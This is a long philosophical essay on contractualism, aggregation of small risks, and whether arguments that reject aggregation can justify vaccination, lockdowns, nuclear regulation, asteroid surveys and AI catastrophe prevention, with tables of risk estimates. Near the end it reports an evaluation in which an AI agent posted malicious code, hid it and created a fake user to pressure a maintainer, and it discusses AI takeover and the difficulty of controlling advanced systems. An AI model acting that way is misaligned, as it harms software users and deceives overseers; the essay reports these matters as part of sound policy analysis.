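Suppose your car needs new brakes, but you would rather give the money to a hospital to complete a collection for a dying patient. Driving with the old brakes would raise each pedestrian's risk of death by one in a million. It still seems you must fix the brakes or stop driving. Although the patient can ask for your money, he can't ask you to endanger pedestrians to raise it.

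This answers the spending charge against rules that operators pay to follow. The money a nuclear company spends on inspections was never available for Donald, because the company may not run the plant without them. But this works only if the duty not to endanger people is a condition on running the plant. Giving the neighbours' claims extra weight wouldn't be enough. The reactor requirement described earlier lowers each neighbour's lifetime risk by 1 in 280,000, so even if endangering someone were a hundred times worse than failing to save them, a dying patient's claim would still be 2,800 times as strong as a neighbour's.

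Contractualists have proposed conditions of this kind. As *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* explains, Rahul Kumar thinks people under flight paths can accept air travel if airlines take due care and compensate anyone they injure. Yunmeng Cai adds that people in danger can reasonably reject a principle if we could get a similar benefit at a lower risk. Neighbours of a nuclear plant can therefore insist on better backup power, since customers would still get their electricity.

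It is hard to decide how much safety the neighbours can insist on. Suppose the requirement costs each of a million customers 10 cents a year and lowers each neighbour's risk by 1 in 20 million a year, which is worth about 69 cents at the US Department of Transportation's value. Under pairwise comparison, each neighbour has a stronger claim than any customer, so the company must meet the requirement. With 300,000 neighbours, this costs about $6.7 million for each life saved, which is reasonable. But the company must also meet the requirement if only one person lives near the plant, and then it costs $2 trillion for each life saved. So when each customer pays very little, the strict ban can require far too much safety.

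The duty not to endanger people also supports only some of the policies. Speed limits and vehicle inspections restrain drivers, and a government that builds a road is partly responsible for its dangers, so it may have to pay for crash barriers. Seat belts mainly protect the people who wear them, so the duty gives little support for requiring them. Nobody is responsible for an asteroid or a volcano, so the duty doesn't support asteroid detection or protecting the city below the volcano.

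However, it could apply to some catastrophes. *Risking Future Generations* (Kumar 2018) argues that a policy can wrong future people by putting them at risk. If companies that build dangerous AI systems also impose risks on people, the same reasoning would support rules for those companies, though it wouldn't require a bystander like Arthur to pay for research.

### Do we have to get vaccinated?

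Vaccination is harder to classify, because someone who refuses a vaccine may infect others. Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu (2018), in *The moral obligation to be vaccinated*, argue that contractualism requires people to get vaccinated if they safely can. If each unvaccinated person has, say, a 0.1 per cent chance of infecting somebody, people at risk can reasonably ask others to avoid this when the precaution is only a small burden. The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine meets this condition, since its most serious side effect, a bleeding disorder, affects about one in 40,000 vaccinated children.

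The philosopher Marcel Verweij objected that contractualism asks for excessive precautions against flu. The people most vulnerable to flu respond poorly to the vaccine, so they are safest if everyone else has it too. Giubilini and his co-authors reply that vaccinating everyone isn't an excessive precaution when all we ask of each person is an injection.

Their argument can justify vaccination even when it isn't in a person's own interest. Chickenpox is rarely dangerous for a healthy child, who might be slightly better off without the vaccine. If so, the ex ante defence of vaccination fails for that child, but the parents still have a reason to vaccinate because the child could infect other people and endanger them. The argument doesn't apply to tetanus, which people can't catch from one another.

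A duty to get vaccinated is also different from a duty to buy vaccines. It requires parents to accept an injection the health ministry offers, but it doesn't require the ministry to buy the vaccine rather than treat a patient. For a baby who would otherwise catch measles, the vaccine is mainly a form of help.

Giubilini and colleagues have another argument that might apply to spending. Most people accept a duty of easy rescue, which requires you to save someone from serious harm if you can do so with little sacrifice. Giubilini and colleagues extend this duty to groups. They argue that a community should achieve herd immunity if it can do so with a small sacrifice from each member, and that fairness requires each member to do their part.

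We could extend this argument to asteroid surveys or AI research, which cost each taxpayer very little. But saving Donald would be an easy rescue too. If his treatment costs a billion dollars, each American would pay about $3. The duty of easy rescue therefore supports all three, and we can't use it to decide which should come first. We could raise taxes to fund them all, but we couldn't keep adding rescues indefinitely, since a thousand patients like Donald would cost each American about $3,000.

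### Locking down the students

During the COVID-19 pandemic, contractualists could apply these ideas to a real policy. In September 2020, Manchester Metropolitan University students had to stay in their accommodation, although most of them had little to fear from the virus. In *Costa, cancer and coronavirus* (2021), Stephen John, who wrote about the prevention paradox, and Emma Curran defend lockdowns on contractualist grounds. They reject cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's good and bad effects across everyone.

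One of John and Curran's two objections to cost-benefit analysis is that it allows trivial complaints to count. They imagine a Costa Coffee representative telling the government that the costs of a lockdown exceed the benefits once it adds up everyone's annoyance at missing their daily coffee. John and Curran think that annoyance is irrelevant when lives are at stake, just as the football viewers' frustration is irrelevant to whether Jones should be rescued.

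The other objection is that cost-benefit analysis ignores who is endangering whom. Suppose the benefits of breast cancer screening would outweigh its costs even if the government forced every woman between 50 and 70 to attend. Forcing them would still seem wrong, because a woman who skips screening endangers nobody else. But the students might infect other people, so John and Curran think restricting them is a form of self-defence, like restraining someone waving a knife at passers-by.

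In a pandemic, everyone may both catch the virus and pass it on. John and Curran therefore start from a strict lockdown for everyone and ask which exceptions we could justify to each group. Schoolchildren have a strong complaint against the lockdown, because they lose their education and face little danger from the virus. If nobody has an equally strong complaint against reopening the schools, they should reopen. Students in Cambridge may be free to go out while students in Manchester are not, if fewer people in Cambridge have the virus.

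One objection is that a single student who goes to the pub adds only a tiny risk for anyone else, yet gives up a great deal by staying at home. John and Curran reply that many moral theories face this problem, for example when they ask one person to fly less to protect the climate. A better reply may be that an opponent of aggregation can add risks together when they all fall on the same person. If an older woman meets 1,000 people during the winter, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of giving her a fatal infection, her total risk is about 1 per cent.

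This doesn't help when each person's total risk is small, as with asteroids. It also doesn't settle conflicts between groups who both face death. A lockdown may delay cancer diagnoses, for example, and some patients will die as a result. John and Curran use partial aggregation to resolve such conflicts. In their example, ending the lockdown would give a million elderly people complaints of strength 0.4 each, while keeping it would give 500,000 potential cancer patients complaints of strength 0.7 each. The totals are 400,000 and 350,000, so the lockdown should continue.

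So even this defence of lockdowns modifies the strict ban. The defence may also neglect large numbers of people at low risk. John and Curran suggest that if a lockdown delayed diagnosis for very many people who were each unlikely to have cancer, those people's risks might be irrelevant compared with the risks of COVID-19. But as Geoffrey Rose pointed out, many of the deaths in a population can be among people at low risk.

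John and Curran also allow that we should perhaps compare total benefits and costs when deciding whether to offer screening to all women, though they reject this method for lockdowns. This concession is significant because offering screening is much more like paying for asteroid surveys than a lockdown is, since in both cases nobody is endangering anyone else.

### What does the government owe people it restricts?

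In *Values for victims and vectors of disease*, Kugelberg (2021) agrees that contractualism is better than cost-benefit analysis for judging lockdowns, but replies that John and Curran leave out Scanlon's account of the value of choice. Scanlon thinks we have three kinds of reason to want what happens to us to depend on our own choices, and a lockdown can threaten all three. Choosing helps us get what we want, lets us express our values, and shows that others regard us as competent adults.

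Scanlon illustrates the account with a case in which officials must protect a town from hazardous waste whose dust damages people's lungs. They put up a fence and warn everyone to stay indoors. Some residents go out anyway, because they are curious or forget the warning, and breathe in the dust. Scanlon thinks these residents can't complain if the officials gave everyone a good enough opportunity to avoid the danger.

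The virus is different because people who go out may harm others as well as themselves. On Scanlon's view, someone whom the law prevents from doing wrong loses nothing of moral significance. But going to work or having a party is normally innocent, so Kugelberg thinks banning such things is harder to justify. A government can lock people down only if it also protects them from the harm this does, for example with economic and psychological support. *Trading off lives and livelihoods*, a later article on the same dilemma, lists lost income, social isolation, domestic violence and suicide among the harms.

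Kugelberg's reply strengthens the case for lockdowns but doesn't show how a government should divide its budget between precautions and patients. It may even weaken the case for the volcano project, because residents who choose to stay may have less to complain about if the city gives them good warnings and a way to leave. Nobody can avoid a large asteroid by moving, though, so people who want protection from one have to rely on governments.

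### Does a government owe its citizens protection?

Many people think a government owes its citizens protection from dangers they can't deal with alone. Suppose a town closes its only fire station to pay for one patient's treatment. The residents could object that they paid their taxes and bought their houses on the understanding that there would be a fire service. They have a claim to something the town undertook to provide, which seems different from asking for charity.

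Curran limits her argument in *Longtermism and aggregation* to reasons of beneficence, that is, reasons to do good for others, so it doesn't rule out duties of government. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) write in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the usual case for giving great weight to the far future may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. So a government might have a duty to deal with a danger even if a private donor like Arthur didn't.

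But the patient may be a citizen too. Curran says only that Donald lives in a faraway city. If the city is abroad, the government might put its own residents first. If it is in the same country, the government may owe Donald health care just as it owes protection to the people below the volcano. The duty to protect citizens then applies to both Donald and those people, and we still have to compare their claims.

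Even if Donald is a foreigner, citizenship may not be enough. In their Rethink Priorities essay, Fischer and his co-author doubt that a contractualist could justify helping homeless people in a rich country rather than much worse-off people elsewhere. They also imagine that Bill has maliciously thrown a rock through Ann's window and can either repair the window or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death. Ann has a special claim against Bill, but he should obviously help Carl, so a special claim can strengthen someone's case without being decisive.

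A government could instead guarantee everyone a minimum level of safety. British regulators generally treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as too high for an industrial site to impose on a member of the public. Suppose a government promised to protect its citizens from any outside danger above that level. If the volcano's 0.05 per cent chance of erupting is a yearly figure, the people it threatens face a 1-in-2,000 risk, and the promise would cover them. It wouldn't cover asteroids, since even those over 1 kilometre wide pose a risk to each of us of only about 1 in 2.2 million a year.

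This standard wouldn't reliably exclude AI. Toby Ord estimates a 1-in-10 chance of an AI catastrophe over a hundred years. If most of that danger is that everyone dies, each person's risk of death is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the British limit. Someone who thinks the danger is far smaller would get a different answer, but they would be disagreeing about the size of the danger, not about aggregation. A patient who will die without treatment also faces a greater danger than anyone else, so the guarantee favours the city over Donald only if it excludes illness, and that exclusion seems hard to justify to him.

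Governments often avoid this conflict by giving fire services, hospitals and disaster agencies separate budgets, so an official doesn't have to close a fire station each time a new patient arrives. But somebody still has to set the size of each budget, and the patients could object to that decision. A government could also create a separate budget for preventing AI catastrophes.

### Reasons from outside contractualism

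Another way to keep the ban is to limit it to one part of morality. Scanlon offered contractualism as an account only of what we owe to each other. Frick uses this limit to explain why we should make the mine safer when doing so protects a thousand miners. The trapped miner still has the strongest claim, but total well-being also matters morally and can outweigh that claim if enough lives are at stake.

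This is a form of pluralism, the view that there are several independent kinds of moral reason. A pluralist can say that the government should protect the city below the volcano and that Donald still has a serious complaint. This seems accurate, since the choice leaves someone to die.

Frick's cutoff lies between two and twenty lives saved for each person left to die. A pluralist could therefore approve of the volcano project and reject Arthur's donation, which saves only five. But the case for research would be just as strong if it saved as many people for each untreated patient as the volcano project.

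One reader of the Rethink Priorities essay argued similarly that if the ex ante view gives us only one moral reason among several, we may still have most reason overall to reduce the risk of extinction. The reader also doubted that anyone had fully worked out such a theory, or that it would be plausible.

Pluralists must also explain why total well-being doesn't outweigh Jones's claim. If enough saved lives can outweigh the trapped miner's claim, perhaps enough minutes of watching football can outweigh Jones's. A pluralist could say that only serious harms count towards the total in such cases, but would then have to say which harms are serious enough and whether a tiny risk of death is one of them. Defenders of partial aggregation already struggle with these questions.

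John and Curran reject pluralism for a related reason. They think cost-benefit analysis misrepresents the moral issues in a lockdown, so using it even as one consideration among several would give weight to the wrong things. If the coffee drinkers' annoyance is irrelevant, for example, we shouldn't give it any weight.

### Climate change and broken glass

An opponent of aggregation could also accept the unwelcome conclusion. Fischer comes close to this in his reply to a reader who asked what contractualism recommends on problems such as climate change and wars between great powers, where one person's efforts make only a small difference. He answered that we have to consider what else we could do. When we compare people whom climate change might harm with starving children, he finds it more plausible that we don't owe it to anyone to work on climate change first.

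The reader found this bizarre, since in a world that followed the advice, everyone who might have become a climate scientist would instead take a well-paid job and donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Another reader pointed out, correctly, that the foundation would eventually run out of people who needed bed nets. But there would still be patients who needed very expensive treatment, and under the strict ban they would also come before climate research.

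Fischer partly answers this by saying that people have weaker claims to large amounts of our resources than to small amounts, so a patient whose treatment costs a billion dollars might have a weaker claim than one who needs a bed net. This sounds reasonable, but a contractualist has to explain why a higher cost weakens the claim, since no taxpayer loses much if millions share it. The obvious reason to refuse to pay for the treatment is that the same money could save many other people, but the strict ban doesn't let us add up their claims.

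The same reader raised an example from Derek Parfit. Someone leaves broken glass in the woods, and twenty years later a child steps on it. Any particular child was very unlikely to be the one hurt, so the ex ante view seems to give nobody a strong claim that we should bury the glass. Fischer replied that leaving it there would be callous, and that a contractualist can say so. But if burying the glass meant neglecting someone with an urgent need, the future child couldn't reasonably object to our leaving it.

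This explains why we should bury the glass when it takes only a minute. It doesn't extend to public spending, because the money could nearly always help someone in greater need. If it is callous to ignore a child who might step on glass, it may also be callous to ignore a city that might be buried in ash. But on Fischer's account, this callousness wouldn't give the residents a claim strong enough to compete with Donald's.

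A critic can consistently accept that the objection also condemns these policies. But anyone who measures claims ex ante must then put identified patients ahead of vaccination and road safety whenever the same money could pay for either. Even on the ex post view, a critic who rejects AI research on these grounds must also say publicly that asteroid detection is wrong while there are patients to treat. Few voters would agree, and Fischer says only that we might not owe such work to anyone.

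### What nuclear regulators count

Regulators have to decide how much risk is acceptable without first settling these disputes. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation bases its decisions on the idea of tolerable risk. Risks above an upper level are normally unacceptable whatever the benefits, and those below a lower level are "broadly acceptable". Operators must reduce risks between the two levels unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

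The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its first safety goals in 1983 and adopted the current ones in 1986. Under the current goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death for the average person living within a mile of it, and no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of fatal cancer for the average person living within ten miles. The table converts these goals to approximate yearly risks and compares them with British criteria. The British figure for accidents that kill 50 or more people is from the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, and the figures for nuclear accidents are from the 2014 edition of ONR's safety principles.

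| Criterion | Yearly risk | Does it count the number of deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: highest tolerable risk to a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Britain: broadly acceptable risk to one person | 1 in 1 million | No |
| Britain: industrial accident that kills 50 or more | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 | Yes |
| Britain: nuclear accident that kills 100 or more | At most 1 in 100,000 for a new plant, and ideally 1 in 10 million | Yes |
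| US: early death in a nuclear accident, within a mile | 1 in 2 million | No |
| US: fatal cancer from a nuclear plant, within ten miles | 1 in 500,000 | No |

The limits on risk to one person resemble an ex ante view, since they don't depend on how many people live near the plant. The American cancer goal is meant to protect society as a whole, but it too limits only the average risk per person. A plant beside a large city can meet it as easily as an identical plant beside a village, although an accident near the city could kill far more people. The NRC also has a general goal that nuclear power shouldn't add significantly to society's other risks, but that goal sets no maximum number of deaths.

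The British limits on large accidents take account of the number of deaths only up to a point, since an accident that kills 100 people falls into the same category as one that kills a million. They also treat shared dangers more strictly than separate ones. An accident that would kill 100 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 causes an average of 0.001 deaths a year, and is only just acceptable at a new plant. If 10,000 people each face a separate yearly risk of 1 in a million, the average is 0.01 deaths, ten times as high, but each person's risk is broadly acceptable. A strict opponent of aggregation who measures claims ex post treats shared dangers less strictly than separate ones, because shared dangers give people weaker claims.

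To decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, regulators in both countries also usually estimate the total harm, including deaths, that it would prevent across the affected population. Their practice is therefore a kind of pluralism, which combines a limit on the risk any one person must bear with a separate concern for total harm. This shows that a government can use both kinds of reason and still make decisions, though it doesn't prove that pluralism is correct.

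Both countries are now revising their rules. In its July consultation, ONR (2026) proposes to replace its lower safety objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels". Once a site meets these levels, inspectors should not ask for further improvements, even if they are technically possible. For someone living near a nuclear site, the level for radiation from normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. On the usual assumption that a sievert carries about a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer, the corresponding yearly risk would rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 200,000. All the revised figures in the consultation are radiation doses rather than numbers of deaths.

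ONR plans to publish the new principles by the end of 2026, and to update its risk framework after a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable. The panel follows a taskforce's recommendation that ministers take responsibility for defining the tolerable level, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, an announcement by the NIA, the industry's trade association. The UK government says it will keep safety standards in line with international norms but apply them proportionately, including in relation to cost.

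The US NRC has drafted a change to its radiation standards, which are separate from the safety goals in the table. The draft rule would stop requiring operators to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reports that the draft still keeps the current scientific model, on which even small doses carry some risk. If the model is right, very small doses to enough people will still cause some deaths, so the change would make regulators give less weight to small risks spread over many people.

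These criteria don't settle whether a government should fund a precaution or treat a patient, but they suggest how a regulator might view the risk of an AI catastrophe. In Arthur's case, the country's one-in-a-million lifetime risk is about 1 in 71 million a year, lower than the 1 in 10 million a year that ONR ideally wants for an accident that kills at least 100 people. By that standard, the risk would hardly need attention, although ONR's figure is for a single site and wasn't meant for an accident that could kill 100 million people. On Ord's estimate, however, the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is about 100 times the highest that ONR would accept for a large accident at a new nuclear plant.

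## Is AI catastrophe prevention different from the policies that pass?

Arthur's donation does very little for each citizen, partly because Curran sets the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. Most published estimates are far higher. A critic who rejects AI catastrophe prevention but accepts vaccines, speed limits and reactor inspections must therefore show that those estimates are wrong or identify another difference.

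### How likely is AI to kill people now alive?

In their 2023 essay for Rethink Priorities, Fischer and his co-author noted massive disagreement about the chance of extinction from AI in the next several decades, and called many of the estimates "quite low indeed". Low estimates still exist, but some of the people who build AI now publicly give high ones. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, in September because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also lists Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really,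 really badly", which could include outcomes that kill nobody.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard way of training AI on people's ratings and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects danger even sooner. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano told a Toronto audience in November that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A week later he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and would be significantly more than 10 per cent if developers raced ahead without precautions. He was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

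An AI takeover might not kill everyone. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. He thinks it "reasonably likely many people would die" in the process (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* concludes that large fractions of people would die but that extinction seems unlikely. If a takeover killed a quarter of the population, a 10 per cent chance of one would mean a 2.5 per cent risk of death for each of us.

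Surveys give lower figures than these insiders do. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI scientists, economists and others for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their forecasts from May and June of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, those figures rise to 5 and 10 per cent.

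There are good reasons to doubt all these numbers. No AI catastrophe has happened, so we can't estimate the risk from past frequencies. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, considers treating AI like other things that people have argued could cause extinction, which suggests an average risk of only about 0.005 per cent. But heLnotes that an AI with goals is probably more dangerous than an accident. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, favour spending much more on prevention, but admit that machine learning researchers' answers to an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in the wording of the questions.

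The warnings may also be self-interested. Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report this criticism, but say that dozens of people inside the companies have sounded increasingly frightened in private conversations over several months. Other critics, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, say speculation about extinction distracts from discrimination and other harms that AI already causes. That could be true even if the risk of extinction were high.

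Low estimates have a weakness too. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave AI advances that later happened an average chance of 9.7 per cent, while experts in the field gave them 24.6 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. People can underestimate AI's progress without underestimating its danger, but the LEAP experts think faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

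The table shows what each estimate implies for one person's risk of death.

| Estimate | Event | Chance | One person's risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curran's example | Everyone in a country dies, over a lifetime | 0.0001% | 1 in 1 million |
| Freitas Groff's comparison | Extinction | 0.005% | About 1 in 19,000 |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | Over a tenth of people die, by 2050 | 1% | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
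| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Over a tenth of people die, by 2050 | 5% | Between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 |
| Christiano | Takeover, within a year | About 10% | About 1 in 40, if a quarter of people die |
| Hubinger | Extinction, within a decade | Over 10% | Over 1 in 10 |

Even the comparison Freitas Groff considers gives a risk about 50 times Curran's. Curran chose her number only to illustrate an argument, so it isn't a mistake. But anyone who uses her example to judge real AI safety work needs a reason to think the danger is that small.

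### How much of the danger would a programme have to remove?

If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing you, a programme that removes a hundredth of that danger lowers your risk of death by 1 in 1,000. That is more than the old federal speed limit did for the average American, and about half as much as a lifetime of wearing a seat belt. A single measure that removes a ten-thousandth of the danger lowers your risk by 1 in 100,000, the same reduction as the road programme that was worth $137 to each resident.

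The next table shows the share of the danger from AI that precautions would have to remove to benefit each person as much as an ordinary policy does over a lifetime. "Impossible" means even eliminating the danger wouldn't be enough.

| Policy and lifetime gain | If AI risk is 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccination in India (1 in 70) | 14% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
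| Seat belts in Massachusetts (1 in 550) | 1.8% | 18% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Federal speed limit in the US (1 in 3,100) | 0.3% | 3% | 32% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Measles vaccination in the US (1 in 8,000) | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Surveys for asteroids over 1 km (1 in 34,000) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 59% | Impossible |
| One reactor requirement, for neighbours (1 in 280,000) | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 7% | Impossible |
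| Surveys for city-sized asteroids (1 in 2.7 million) | 0.0004% | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.7% | 37% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 0.005 per cent can consistently say that AI precautions do less for each of us than speed limits. They can say the precautions do less than the reactor requirement only if they also think the precautions would remove less than 7 per cent of that risk. If the risk is 1 per cent, precautions that removed a thirtieth of it would do as much for each of us as speed limits.

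"Removing a ten-thousandth" can mean a relative or an absolute reduction in risk. Fischer and his co-author assume that work against extinction might reduce the risk by one basis point, and they multiply this by the size of the risk, which makes the reduction relative. But a basis point usually means a hundredth of a percentage point. If a project lowered the risk from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent, each person's risk would fall by 1 in 10,000, ten times as much as on their reading. Confusing the two kinds of reduction, a mistake Thorstad warned about, can therefore make AI work look much weaker than its supporters claim.

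Fischer and his co-author write that AI work "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism" if the risk of extinction is high enough, we can reduce it enough, and the danger is near enough to affect people who already exist. In 2023, they doubted that most people held views that would reverse the verdict.

If a bed net has a 0.3 per cent chance of saving its recipient, which is a generous assumption, AI work would have to remove 3 per cent of a 10 per cent danger, or 30 per cent of a 1 per cent danger, to do as much for each person. Hubinger's estimate meets the first half of Fischer's condition, but it is much harder to know whether anyone can meet the second half.

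The comparison also depends on how much the payer can spend. Buying more nets protects more people without protecting any one of them better. Safety research benefits everyone, so the benefit to each person grows with the budget. Suppose $10 billion of research would cut a 10 per cent risk to 9.9 per cent, a gain of 1 in 1,000 for each of us. If the effect is proportional to the money, a $10,000 donation gives each of us a gain of 1 in a billion. Pairwise comparison could then favour nets for a private donor, even if a government's research programme did nearly as much for each person as a net does.

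Fischer's concession also concerns bed nets, and most people who receive them would have survived anyway. A patient like Donald would still come first under the strict ban, whether the money would otherwise go to AI safety or to speed cameras.

### Is there good evidence that AI precautions work?

We have crash records for seat belts and at least one successful deflection for asteroids, but nobody can run the equivalent test on an AI far more capable than any that exists. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping such a system under control. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said that better ways of grading AI systems should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control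 superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything.

Present systems provide some evidence. Christiano described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a task. It then hid what it had done and created a fake user to pressure the software's maintainer. The result is disturbing, but it also shows that evaluators can catch dangerous behaviour. It is unclear whether they could still catch it in a much more capable system.

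An approach could have large benefits even if doubts like Christiano's are justified. If it had a one-in-five chance of controlling an otherwise disastrous system, it would remove a fifth of the danger from that system. At a risk of 10 per cent, that is more than ten times the share it would need to remove to match seat belts. But we can't infer the value of one more grant from the value of the whole approach, because other people might have done the same research anyway.

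Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, though they think 0.5 points is a better guess. To defend the lower figure, they ask us to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This judgement about the package seems plausible to me, but it isn't a measurement, and most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics.

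The LEAP forecasts suggest that slowing AI down could have a larger effect. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent with rapid progress and 2 per cent with slow progress, partly because rapid progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. A policy that cut the chance by a hundredth of that eight-point difference would lower each person's risk of dying by 1 in 12,500 if the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, and by 1 in 1,250 if it killed everyone. But the two scenarios may differ in other ways, and nobody knows how much a given policy would slow progress.

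Precautions can also backfire. Christiano worries that if a company builds a very powerful system and then delays releasing it, someone may steal it and race ahead. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks would take at least months. He admits that few people share this view.

When Curran says that we can't reliably control the far future, she is considering periods of hundreds of thousands of years. Her point is a good reason to doubt plans on that scale, but much weaker grounds for doubting a rule meant to prevent a disaster within ten years, because we know which companies are building the AI systems and can soon see whether they obey the rule.

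A critic could instead say that AI safety lacks a reliable method, however near the danger is. This is partly true of research, but not building systems that nobody can control would clearly work if everyone complied. The uncertainty is whether governments could make them. Vaccination campaigns also depend on compliance. A few refusals don't usually ruin them, but a single reckless developer might cause an AI catastrophe.

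AI rules might also save people from smaller disasters. The median LEAP expert gives a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, most likely through errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. If safety rules would prevent one in five such events, they would have about a 12 per cent chance of preventing one by 2050. By comparison, a survey for city-sized asteroids has at most a 0.4 per cent chance of saving anyone in a century. So although some of the AI events would kill nobody, broad AI rules may be easier to justify than asteroid detection on the ex post view. This doesn't justify measures that would help only in a catastrophe.

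### Are AI rules more like nuclear regulation or charity?

Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger agreed. If they are right, the duty not to endanger people supports safety rules for AI developers, as it does for nuclear operators, whether or not a patient like Donald is waiting for treatment.

Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a 10 per cent chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Even the lowest LEAP figure, which assumes slow progress, is a 0.08 per cent chance by 2030 of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. That is roughly 1 in 6,000 a year, more than 15 times the highest chance Britain's nuclear regulator would accept for an accident at a new plant that kills at least 100 people.

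One difference between nuclear and AI regulation, though, is that the record of past accidents gives nuclear regulators some evidence about how often reactors fail. An AI regulator has no comparable record to check a company's estimate against. This makes it harder to set a sensible limit, but it doesn't obviously favour the developer. If a company wanted to build a new kind of reactor beside a city, we would expect it to show that the reactor was safe before turning it on.

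National rules also protect people less well from AI than from reactor accidents. A country that improves its own reactors makes its residents safer even if other countries do nothing, but if it regulates its own AI companies, a foreign company could still cause a catastrophe that kills its residents. Shulman and Thornley add that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system. Strict rules in one country might therefore give an advantage to less careful developers elsewhere. This is a reason to seek international rules. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

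The interests of people who might benefit from AI count too, because some of them would die if rules that slowed AI also delayed cures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. But many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are poor.

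This creates a problem for an ex post opponent of aggregation. Somebody would almost certainly die because of the delay, while the catastrophe might never happen, so the patients would have much stronger claims. To support the rules, the opponent has to say that the patients can't demand a cure that companies can develop only by endangering everyone else. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the duty not to endanger people rather than on comparing how strong the claims are.

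Governments don't yet regulate AI as strictly as nuclear power. The LEAP experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, but it had already let the company release them. Nuclear operators, by contrast, need permission before they start a reactor. Some AI companies want stricter treatment, and Fortune (2026) describes calls for voluntary steps to slow development and for binding rules for every company.

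Public spending on safety research resembles charity more than regulation does, because the same money could treat Donald. A government could avoid that conflict by making developers pay for the research as a condition of building powerful systems. It couldn't fund asteroid detection this way, because there is nobody to charge. So a critic who cares about who creates a danger has more reason to support AI rules than asteroid surveys.

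### Would the benefits go to people alive today?

Much of the philosophical criticism concerns people who don't exist yet. Fischer and his co-author argue that any particular future person has an extremely weak claim to our help because that person is so unlikely to be born, given that a man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime. On their view, this would be a serious objection to AI safety work if that work mattered only because it might allow trillions of people to exist.

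Many people now alive could die in an AI catastrophe. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If this happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2039. Someone who is 40 today would be 64 in 2050. Hubinger and Christiano expect the danger much sooner.

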